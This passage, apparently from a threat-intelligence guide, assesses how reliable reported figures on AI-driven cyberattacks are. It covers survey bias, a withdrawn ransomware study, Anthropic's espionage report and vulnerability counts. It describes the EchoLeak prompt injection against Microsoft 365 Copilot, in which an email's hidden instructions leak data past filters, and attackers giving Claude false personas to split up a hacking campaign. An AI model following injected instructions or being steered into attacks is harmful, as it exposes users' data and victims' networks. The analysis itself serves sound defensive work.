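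"AI security incident" has no settled meaning outside the databases. One manager might count the theft of invoices through an AI email assistant, which is an attack on an AI system. Another might count an employee pasting client data into a chatbot, and a third a phishing email that looked machine-written, though neither is an attack on an AI system.

Errors of memory and judgement can push the result either way. A firm that never noticed the hidden text in its email will honestly answer "no", which lowers the figure. For rare events, though, mistaken "yes" answers tend to matter more, because so many more firms can give them. If 2% of firms had an incident and 80% of those report it, while 5% of the other firms wrongly say they had one, the survey finds:

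measured rate = 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5%

That is more than three times the true rate, and three-quarters of the reported incidents did not happen.

Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a security company, had more than 1,500 respondents. Its headline is that 87% of security professionals are seeing more AI-driven threats. The sample is large enough that, if it were random, chance alone would move that figure by less than two percentage points in either direction.

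The headline's wording is a bigger problem. The 87% figure is the share of people who see more threats, and a threat is not an incident. The figure also doesn't show how many more threats they see, since it would include someone who noticed three such threats this year and two last year. The owner of the accounting firm can't get an incident rate or a forecast from it.

The definition of "AI-driven" is also a problem, because respondents need to know how the attacker worked, and defenders rarely see that. A phishing email without spelling mistakes may come from a language model or from a criminal who writes well. The survey is decent evidence that security staff are worried, and Darktrace has a commercial interest in that worry because it sells network monitoring.

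### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Figures about AI and attacks can be wrong well before the press reports them. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", in which criminals use software to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four authors were from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two from the security company Safe Security.

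Siegel and colleagues named eight ransomware groups that they considered users of AI, and attributed all 2,272 recorded attacks by those groups to "AI-enabled Threat Actors", whether or not each attack involved AI. If a group had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note, they would have counted all of its attacks.

The total has a less obvious fault. The paper gives it as 2,811 "recorded" ransomware events, which sounds like all the attacks in some database. But a later table lists ten "AI associated" groups, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The total therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware group in the world. Two of the ten, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199, are missing from the list of eight, which explains the percentage:

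2,272 / (2,272 + 340 + 199) = 80.83%

The well-known figure apparently covers only attacks by ten groups and gives the share carried out by eight of them. Including attacks by other groups would have lowered it. The paper's table also describes the other two groups, Play and Medusa, as AI-associated, so counting every group with that label would have given 100%.

The evidence that the eight groups used AI is also thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (three-quarters), the paper cites CISA advisories. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of these advisories mention AI. For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction that can't show the group used AI in 2024.

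Other examples in the paper are wrong. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were worms from 2017 that spread by following fixed instructions. Its list of attackers who use AI includes baller423 and star23, the Hugging Face accounts behind the malicious models that JFrog described. Those models threatened people who downloaded them, but distributing a malicious model is not the same as using AI to attack.

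In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) still repeated the figure, telling security professionals that 80.83% of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic came from comprehensive, real-world data. Readers could not tell from the article that the number was based on a list of group names.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to the extract in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont argued that companies that respond to attacks keep finding that attackers get in the same ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT announced a revised version.

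Beaumont's evidence gives good reason to doubt that AI had transformed ransomware, but it doesn't show how many groups used AI. An investigator would record a familiar method of entry even if the attacker had used a model to find the unpatched device or write the email that stole the password. The true share is still unknown after the withdrawal.

### Anthropic's account of an AI-run espionage campaign

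Two weeks after MIT withdrew the paper, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which contains much more direct evidence of AI use. The report describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese and state-sponsored.

MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK. According to its summary, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. They split the work into small tasks and gave Claude false personas so that it would not recognise the requests as an attack. The agents then looked for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through networks and extracted data.

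Victims could not have learned most of this on their own, because their logs might show a scan followed by a login, but not whether a person or a model chose the next step. Anthropic could see what Claude tried and what it reported, but a model can report a success that did not happen. A full account would need logs from both Anthropic and the victims.

The report's best-known figure is the percentage of the attack that was autonomous. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the doubts about it. Any such percentage depends on what one counts. Suppose an agent takes 990 steps in an attack and a person takes ten. The attack is 99% autonomous by number of steps, but it could not have happened without the person if those ten steps include choosing the victim and deciding which data to steal. The share would be different if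 measured by hours of work or by importance. Outsiders can't calculate any of these shares because they don't have the logs.

Critics also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so a company that feared it had been targeted had nothing to search for in its own records. One can argue for leaving them out because attackers change servers quickly, a published list shows them what the defender noticed, and an AI company can warn known victims privately. But a private warning reaches only the victims that Anthropic identified. If the same group had attacked another organisation with a different company's model, Anthropic would not have seen it, and published indicators might have been that organisation's only way to detect the attack.

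The basic facts about the campaign seem to come from one investigation by one company. The 34 reports in the AI Incident Database and MITRE's entry make the campaign look better confirmed, but some of those reports, including the one from Ars Technica, question the investigation's conclusions.

Anthropic published its espionage report about two months after detecting the campaign, which is fast for an espionage investigation but slow for a defender. Later reports have covered many more groups. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and threat reports, attaches 37 of Anthropic's group labels to the company's September 2026 misuse report and one to the espionage report. The espionage report studies a single case and the misuse report is a round-up, so the difference doesn't mean that misuse grew 37-fold. Anthropic has also changed its numbering from four digits (GTG-1002) to five (GTG-04001),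 so readers can't tell from the labels alone whether an old group is among the new ones.

Some first-party reports include information that harms the company publishing them, and that information deserves more trust. For example, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, although only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A company that discovers misuse nobody else has noticed is under much less pressure to disclose it.

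### Two counts of exploited flaws

Figures about software flaws are easier to test. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, used statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws. Greig (2026, in *Google*) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Readers can compare such totals with the CVE list.

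The number of exploited flaws depends heavily on who is counting. Google counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 for the first six months of 2026.

Google and VulnCheck probably count different things. Google's figure covers flaws that became public during the period, whereas VulnCheck's covers flaws first known to have been exploited during the period, apparently regardless of their age. Each company also counts only the exploitation it knows about. According to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026), Google reported 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed) for 2025 but warned that the number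 reflected what it had tracked and might change.

The Next Web reports that VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew by 10% from the previous six months, while published CVE records grew by 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to new records was 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. A company that forecast attacks from the growth of the CVE list would have expected far too many.

The two reports seem to contradict each other on AI. Google's researchers wrote that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovering and exploiting flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Its researcher Patrick Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

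But VulnCheck's comparison concerns how flaws were found, whereas Google mainly suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare the old and repaired versions of a program, work out what the repair fixed, and attack users who have not yet updated. VulnCheck's 14 would not include such an attack if a person had discovered the flaw. The 1.3% may also rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the newest discoveries.

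Google's evidence for the suggestion is limited, and its researchers say only that it "is possible". Their example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an autonomous research agent discovered. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The case shows that AI can find a serious flaw and that attackers move fast, but it doesn't show that the attackers used AI. Skilled groups have exploited new flaws within days before.

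Epoch AI is more explicit about such limits in its analysis of a jump in severe flaws in July 2026. It used only records from 21 well-known organisations to keep out poor-quality submissions. It notes that public records omit undisclosed flaws, and that easier discovery may explain only part of the jump.

### Official warnings in Britain and Japan

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has no product to sell and hears from victims in every industry. On 24 November 2026, it warned in its notice *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) summarises the notice in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* but gives no number of attacks, so a reader can't tell whether "marked" means 20% more or ten times as many.

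The NCSC has fairly good grounds for saying that AI was involved, because it names the tools. They are "agentic offensive frameworks" that security testers originally used to probe their own systems. The most prominent is Artex, and the others are Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. These frameworks work quickly and search exhaustively, but they exploit only familiar weaknesses, and for now they make so much noise that defenders can easily detect them. If attackers switched to them from quieter methods, the NCSC would hear about more attacks even if the number of attacks had not changed.

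Three weeks earlier, officials had given a different account, saying that AI was uncovering far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both accounts could be true if attackers switched to AI tools without attacking more often, or if reports from the autumn reached the agency late. A published count would help to settle the question. Readers can check even less of the agency's formal assessments, such as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, because these draw partly on classified intelligence. The practical advice depends less on the numbers, because the agency says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

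Japan has a count of reported incidents, which Britain lacks. Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for the whole of September, so the daily average rose from about ten to about 52.

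The law requires companies to file these reports, so the figure does not depend on what journalists find interesting. But it isn't a count of attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can oblige many of its customers to report. Nippon.com writes that such cases are increasingly common. Companies also report incidents when they discover them, so alarming news could raise the figure by leading companies to search their systems and find older break-ins. Excluding financial and telecoms firms lowers the figure. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population, so it counts many people more than once.

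Figures for the same year can also cover different categories. The commission counted 1,256 cases of unauthorised access in the year to March 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* gives 19,417 for that year because it includes every kind of personal data breach, including those at government agencies. Someone who compared the 2,094 cases of unauthorised access since April with the 19,417 would wrongly conclude that cases had fallen sharply, when they had already passed the previous year's 1,256.

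The claim that AI contributed to the surge is an inference. Nippon.com writes that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, but gives no number. Xinhua's article on the same data does not mention AI. An article from the Turkish news site Haberler, *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), links AI to 193 cases in October, up 138% from September. The headline refers to data breaches carried out with AI, but the summary calls the 193 cases only "cyber incidents". The 193 must come from a narrower count, since the official count had reached 830 by the middle of the month.

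The Japanese surge began at about the time the NCSC noticed AI frameworks in Britain, which fits an AI explanation, but a flaw in one widely used cloud service could have produced a similar jump. Japan's commission could test the AI explanation by asking companies which attack tools they found in their logs. The answers would be most useful while the frameworks are still noisy enough to recognise.

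## Combining sources into threat intelligence

A reader who can't check one company's figure can look for the same event in other sources. Agreement is good evidence if those sources are based on separate investigations, but public sources on AI attacks often copy from one another.

### How merging multiplies errors

Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that a certain kind of source is four times as likely to publish it if it is true. One such source raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three whose authors investigated separately would raise them much further:

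odds = 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%

If the second and third sources copied the first, the odds that the claim is true are still only 4 to 1, which is a 20% chance of error. An analyst who missed the copying and treated the sources as independent would put that chance at under 2%.

Merging also combines fields from different databases, and any field can be wrong. Suppose an entry takes the product from one source, the attack technique from a second and the harm from a third, and these fields are right 95%, 80% and 90% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, all three fields are right only about 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90).

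Attempts to combine sources sometimes fail because two people use the same word differently. The GMF scheme for labelling incidents, for example, records the goal of the AI system, such as recognising faces. In their review for Orange, Krawczyk and colleagues describe this correctly in one passage, but in another they write that the scheme covers "what the adversary intended to achieve". Someone who built a tool from the second passage would record face recognition as an attacker's goal.

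Merging sources also tends to remove caveats, because a merged database usually has a field for a number but none for its author's warnings. In their review, Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database (AIID) as showing that convolutional neural networks, often used to recognise images, are among the most attacked models. In that study, *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) also took scenarios from the research literature, so not all 89 came from those two databases. They warn that AIID lacks clear information on the models involved in the attacks, which a ranking of attacked models needs. Krawczyk and colleagues mention neither point in their review.

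### What the Orange review means by "reliable"

Krawczyk and colleagues asked how threat intelligence for AI differs from ordinary threat intelligence, which sources could supply it, and how reliable those sources are. They also asked how it would help security tools and how to compare new files with known malicious ones. They searched databases such as Google Scholar and Scopus for six phrases, including "AI vulnerabilities" and "AI incidents database", and followed up references in the papers they found. They do not report how many papers this produced. The second phrase is nearly AIID's full name, so that database was almost certain to feature prominently.

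They conclude that ATLAS and AIID "are the most mature and reliable" sources, that AVID needs more contributors, and that many specialised datasets have quality problems. But they do not report checking ATLAS or AIID records against outside evidence. Their findings on AIID cover only how completely its entries are filled in. Nearly all have the basic fields, such as a title and a date, but the optional labels are patchy.

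"Reliable" therefore seems to mean well organised and well maintained, which is enough for some uses. ATLAS gives analysts common names for techniques, and AIID links to articles about alleged harms. But AIID's editors don't decide whether allegations are true, and neither source can show how often attacks happen. A company that wants a list of files to block needs a different source.

The review's descriptions of sources also need checking. It states that AVID does not cover deployment, the stage when people use a system, but the example AVID report it reproduces is filed under deployment.

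### Two claims traced back

Krawczyk and colleagues take their review's judgement of prompt datasets from HiddenLayer's blog, where the company offered its grades only as its researchers' opinion. They credit HiddenLayer when they list the grades, but not in their conclusion, where they call two of the recommended datasets "reliable for research". Someone who reads both the blog and the conclusion might mistake one favourable judgement for two independent ones.

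Krawczyk and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Olutimehin and others for the second claim, that an analysis of a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset" recorded 500 attacks, of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. These percentages correspond to 268, 176 and 56 records, so they are at least consistent with a total of 500.

MITRE does not appear to offer a dataset with this name, although the name suggests that MITRE published it. The 500 records can't have come from ATLAS's public case studies, because there were only 33 of those in September 2025. MITRE has mentioned an anonymised community dataset of real attacks and vulnerabilities, but no public information connects the records to it. It is not known who published the dataset or whether its records describe real attacks, laboratory tests or invented examples. Until someone can trace individual records to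 an event or an experiment, the figure should not be used to estimate how often attackers target AI.

### The email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Accounts of better-documented attacks can also change as they pass between sources. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's files, emails and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found a way to make it leak data and reported the flaw to Microsoft. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes how the attack, known as EchoLeak, worked.

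The attacker sends an email that looks like an ordinary business document but contains instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's filter misses them because they read like a message to a person. When the recipient later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions, and puts sensitive data into the web address of an image. When the recipient's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data with the request.

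Microsoft blocked image requests to most outside sites. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) explains that the researchers got around this block through SharePoint and the Teams invitation process. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install.

The date of disclosure is uncertain in some copies of a report. Aim Labs' account, Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), is now dated 31 May on Cato Networks' website. That was a Saturday, but Dark Reading reported that the research came out on a Wednesday. It was more likely published on Wednesday 11 June, when Microsoft published the CVE record.

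### What each database recorded

The one-sentence description in CVE-2025-32711 mentions "Ai command injection" and information disclosure but not email, so a search for email attacks would miss it. The copy in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows a dash in place of the affected version and a tag for products that run only on the maker's servers.

Microsoft labels the flaw CWE-74, a broad type that covers many kinds of injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record last modified in August 2025, lists it as CWE-77, command injection. Microsoft has apparently changed its label since then. Neither label is the specific type for prompt injection.

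Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3, and NIST scored it at 7.5. Microsoft judged that the attack could alter some data and affect more than the vulnerable component, while NIST judged that it could do neither. Both judged that the attack needs no user involvement, although the email does nothing until someone asks Copilot a question. INCIBE lists only the 9.3, and *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the entry published by the security company Intruder, lists only the 7.5, so someone who read just one of them would not know that Microsoft and NIST disagreed.

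GCVE's copy shows an update on 3 November 2026, but the CISA assessment in it, which lists exploitation as "none", dates from 14 June 2025, three days after publication. In November 2026, a forecasting model still gave the flaw a 7% chance of exploitation, higher than for about 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had fixed it 18 months earlier. A company that set its priorities by this forecast would rank a flaw it can do nothing about above most others.

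The AI Incident Database stores the BleepingComputer and Dark Reading articles, but neither article's page lists an incident. The database's incident list for *Microsoft 365 Copilot* has one entry, about a different flaw. That entry, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, describes how users could get Copilot to summarise files without leaving a trace in the company's logs. Microsoft reportedly fixed that flaw in August 2025 without assigning a CVE identifier.

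EchoLeak has a CVE record but is missing from AIID's list for the product. The log flaw is on that list but reportedly has no CVE record, which is a good reason to combine the two sources. AIID's rules may explain the difference. Its editors normally don't count unexploited vulnerabilities as incidents, but the log flaw could already have left gaps in companies' logs through ordinary use. EchoLeak could also be listed under another product name.

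MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) organises its information by technique and gives each technique a maturity label. Aim Labs' test on a released product would support the label "demonstrated". But a technique's label covers every use of it, so an analyst should not copy the label into an entry on a single attack. Even within ATLAS, a sub-technique can have a different label from its parent. Acquiring public AI artifacts is "realized", for example, but its sub-technique of collecting datasets is only "demonstrated".

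Others have mapped the flaw to different techniques. Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, a page on the code-hosting site GitHub, files it under exploitation of a public-facing application. The security company Aviatrix lists both prompt injection and "Brute Force". Brute force usually means guessing passwords, and it played no part in Aim Labs' attack.

The *Agent Incident Registry* lists EchoLeak as a demonstration without realised harm. Enkrypt AI's online version also records what an agent could reach and whether a safeguard worked. Those details matter for EchoLeak because the attack got past both Microsoft's filter and its restrictions on image requests, and the CVE record mentions neither safeguard.

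### From "no known cases" to "exploited in the wild"

The sources differ most on whether anyone used the attack. Dark Reading wrote that there were no known cases of compromised customers and quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company could address the problem "before our customers were impacted". BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft had no evidence of exploitation, "so this flaw impacted no customers". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a theft can go unnoticed. Aim Security wrote on its *EchoLeak* page that Microsoft "has confirmed" that no customers were affected.

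All of these statements depend on Microsoft's own account. Microsoft could search its logs better than anyone else, but it also had an interest in finding no victims. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), relies on a secondary report for the same point, so it is not independent confirmation. The "real-world" in its title refers to the product, not to any victim.

Aviatrix lists CVE-2025-32711 as "exploited in the wild", which contradicts both Microsoft and CISA. EIP's exploit-tracking page for the flaw lists four "public exploits", but a summary on the page, labelled as AI-analysed, describes one of them as scripts that detect the attack and apply protections.

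A merged database that kept the most alarming value for each field would record a flaw with a severity of 9.3, four public exploits and attacks in the wild. A majority vote on whether the flaw had been exploited would give a better answer, but partly because it would count Microsoft's statement several times.

### Writing one sound entry

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by keeping the evidence for each claim next to it. The entry below uses the Admiralty scale, a long-established system for grading intelligence. It grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the claim from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean there is no basis for a judgement. The grades are illustrative, and another analyst might choose slightly different ones.

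| Field | Entry | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Aim Labs, Microsoft | – |
| Observed | In a test, a crafted email made Copilot leak data | Aim Labs ran the attack, and Microsoft accepted and fixed the flaw | B1 |
| Inferred | The technique is prompt injection | Analyst's reading of Aim Labs' account | B2 |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | A1 |
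| Affected version | | | |
| Status | Fixed on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 | Microsoft, through BleepingComputer | B2 |
| Severity | 9.3 and 7.5 | Microsoft and NIST | – |
| Exploitation | None known in June 2025 | Microsoft and CISA | B2 |
| Disputed claim | Exploited in the wild | Aviatrix | F4 |
| Attacker | | | |
| Next check of exploitation | June 2027, or on any report of a victim | Analyst's choice | – |

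Recording the source of each claim takes the most time, because the analyst has to trace it back to whoever made the observation. At ten minutes per record, tracing the roughly 109,000 CVE records published in 2026 would take one person about ten years of full-time work. A security team has time to do this only for records that might change a decision.

Separating observation from inference requires reading the original account, which may be long and technical, but it lets a later reader reject an inference without discarding the observation. For example, if MITRE introduced a better weakness type for this kind of attack, only the "inferred" row would need to change.

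Grading the source and the claim separately requires two judgements, and analysts will sometimes disagree about both. A single score is quicker but hides the reason for doubt. Venčkauskas and colleagues describe one method that worked best when the trustworthiness of the feed counted for 30% of the score and its content for 70%. Suppose both are rated from 0 to 1. With those weights, a fully trusted source with a weak claim gets the same score as a doubtful source with a stronger one:

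0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

In the first case the analyst should look for better evidence from the same source, and in the second for a better source.

STIX, a common machine-readable format for threat intelligence, has an optional confidence value from 0 to 100. Its specification includes a suggested conversion from Admiralty claim grades, in which 1 becomes 90, 2 becomes 70 and 4 becomes 30. The conversion leaves out the letter that grades the source, so a team that exports entries in STIX should put that grade in a separate field. The team should also omit the confidence value if nobody has assessed the claim, since a default of 50 would look like a judgement.

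Merging duplicates is easy if both records have a CVE identifier. Without one, an analyst has to compare dates, products and methods, and may merge separate flaws or miss duplicates. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another prompt injection flaw in the same product. It resembles EchoLeak in a short summary, but Varonis found it, the attack used crafted web addresses, and its identifier is CVE-2026-42824. Software that matched records by product and technique could merge the two, making it look as if Microsoft's 2025 fix had failed. The EchoLeak entry should therefore link to SearchLeak as a related flaw and keep its own sources.

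If an entry has an expiry date, someone has to recheck it by then, or the team will lose information that may still be true. The right date depends on the claim. Aim Labs' test result will remain true of Copilot in early 2025, but "none known" can become false at any time, and an IP address may need rechecking within days.

An empty field is better than a guess, which looks like any other value once someone has copied it, even though empty fields cause problems for software that expects a value and make charts look incomplete. The version field in this entry is empty because Microsoft gives no version number. "All versions" would be a guess, and could make a scanner flag a service that Microsoft has already fixed. The attacker field is empty because no attack outside the tests is known, and "unknown attacker" would suggest that there had been one.

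### When speed matters more

Attackers can exploit a new flaw within days and abandon a server within hours, so a carefully checked entry may arrive too late to help. In a survey that Venčkauskas and colleagues describe, most of the 30 European experts wanted to drop completeness from the list of quality measures, partly because pursuing it could make intelligence late and less useful.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the firm would do with the information. It should act at once if:

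chance that the warning is true and relevant × loss avoided > cost of acting

Suppose the accounting firm sees an unconfirmed report of a new attack on its email assistant. It estimates a 2% chance of losing $20,000, so acting is worth up to $400. Requiring approval for outgoing mail for a day might cost $100, so the firm should do it immediately. Switching the assistant off for a week might cost $3,000, which is worth doing only if the chance is above 15%. It is sensible to trace the report to its source before switching the assistant off, but not to delay the approval requirement while doing so.

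Speed would have helped Copilot's customers little, since Microsoft fixed the flaw before publishing the record. It could have helped the makers of other assistants more. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Dark Reading that the company had already found several similar flaws in other platforms.

A team can also publish quickly and check later. Its first entry might contain only the claim, the source, a low grade and an expiry date two days away, which takes a minute or two to write. But other databases may copy this version and never import the correction, as happened with the false SQLite records. The early entry therefore needs to have its grade and expiry date in fields that other databases import, because they are likely to omit a warning in a separate note.
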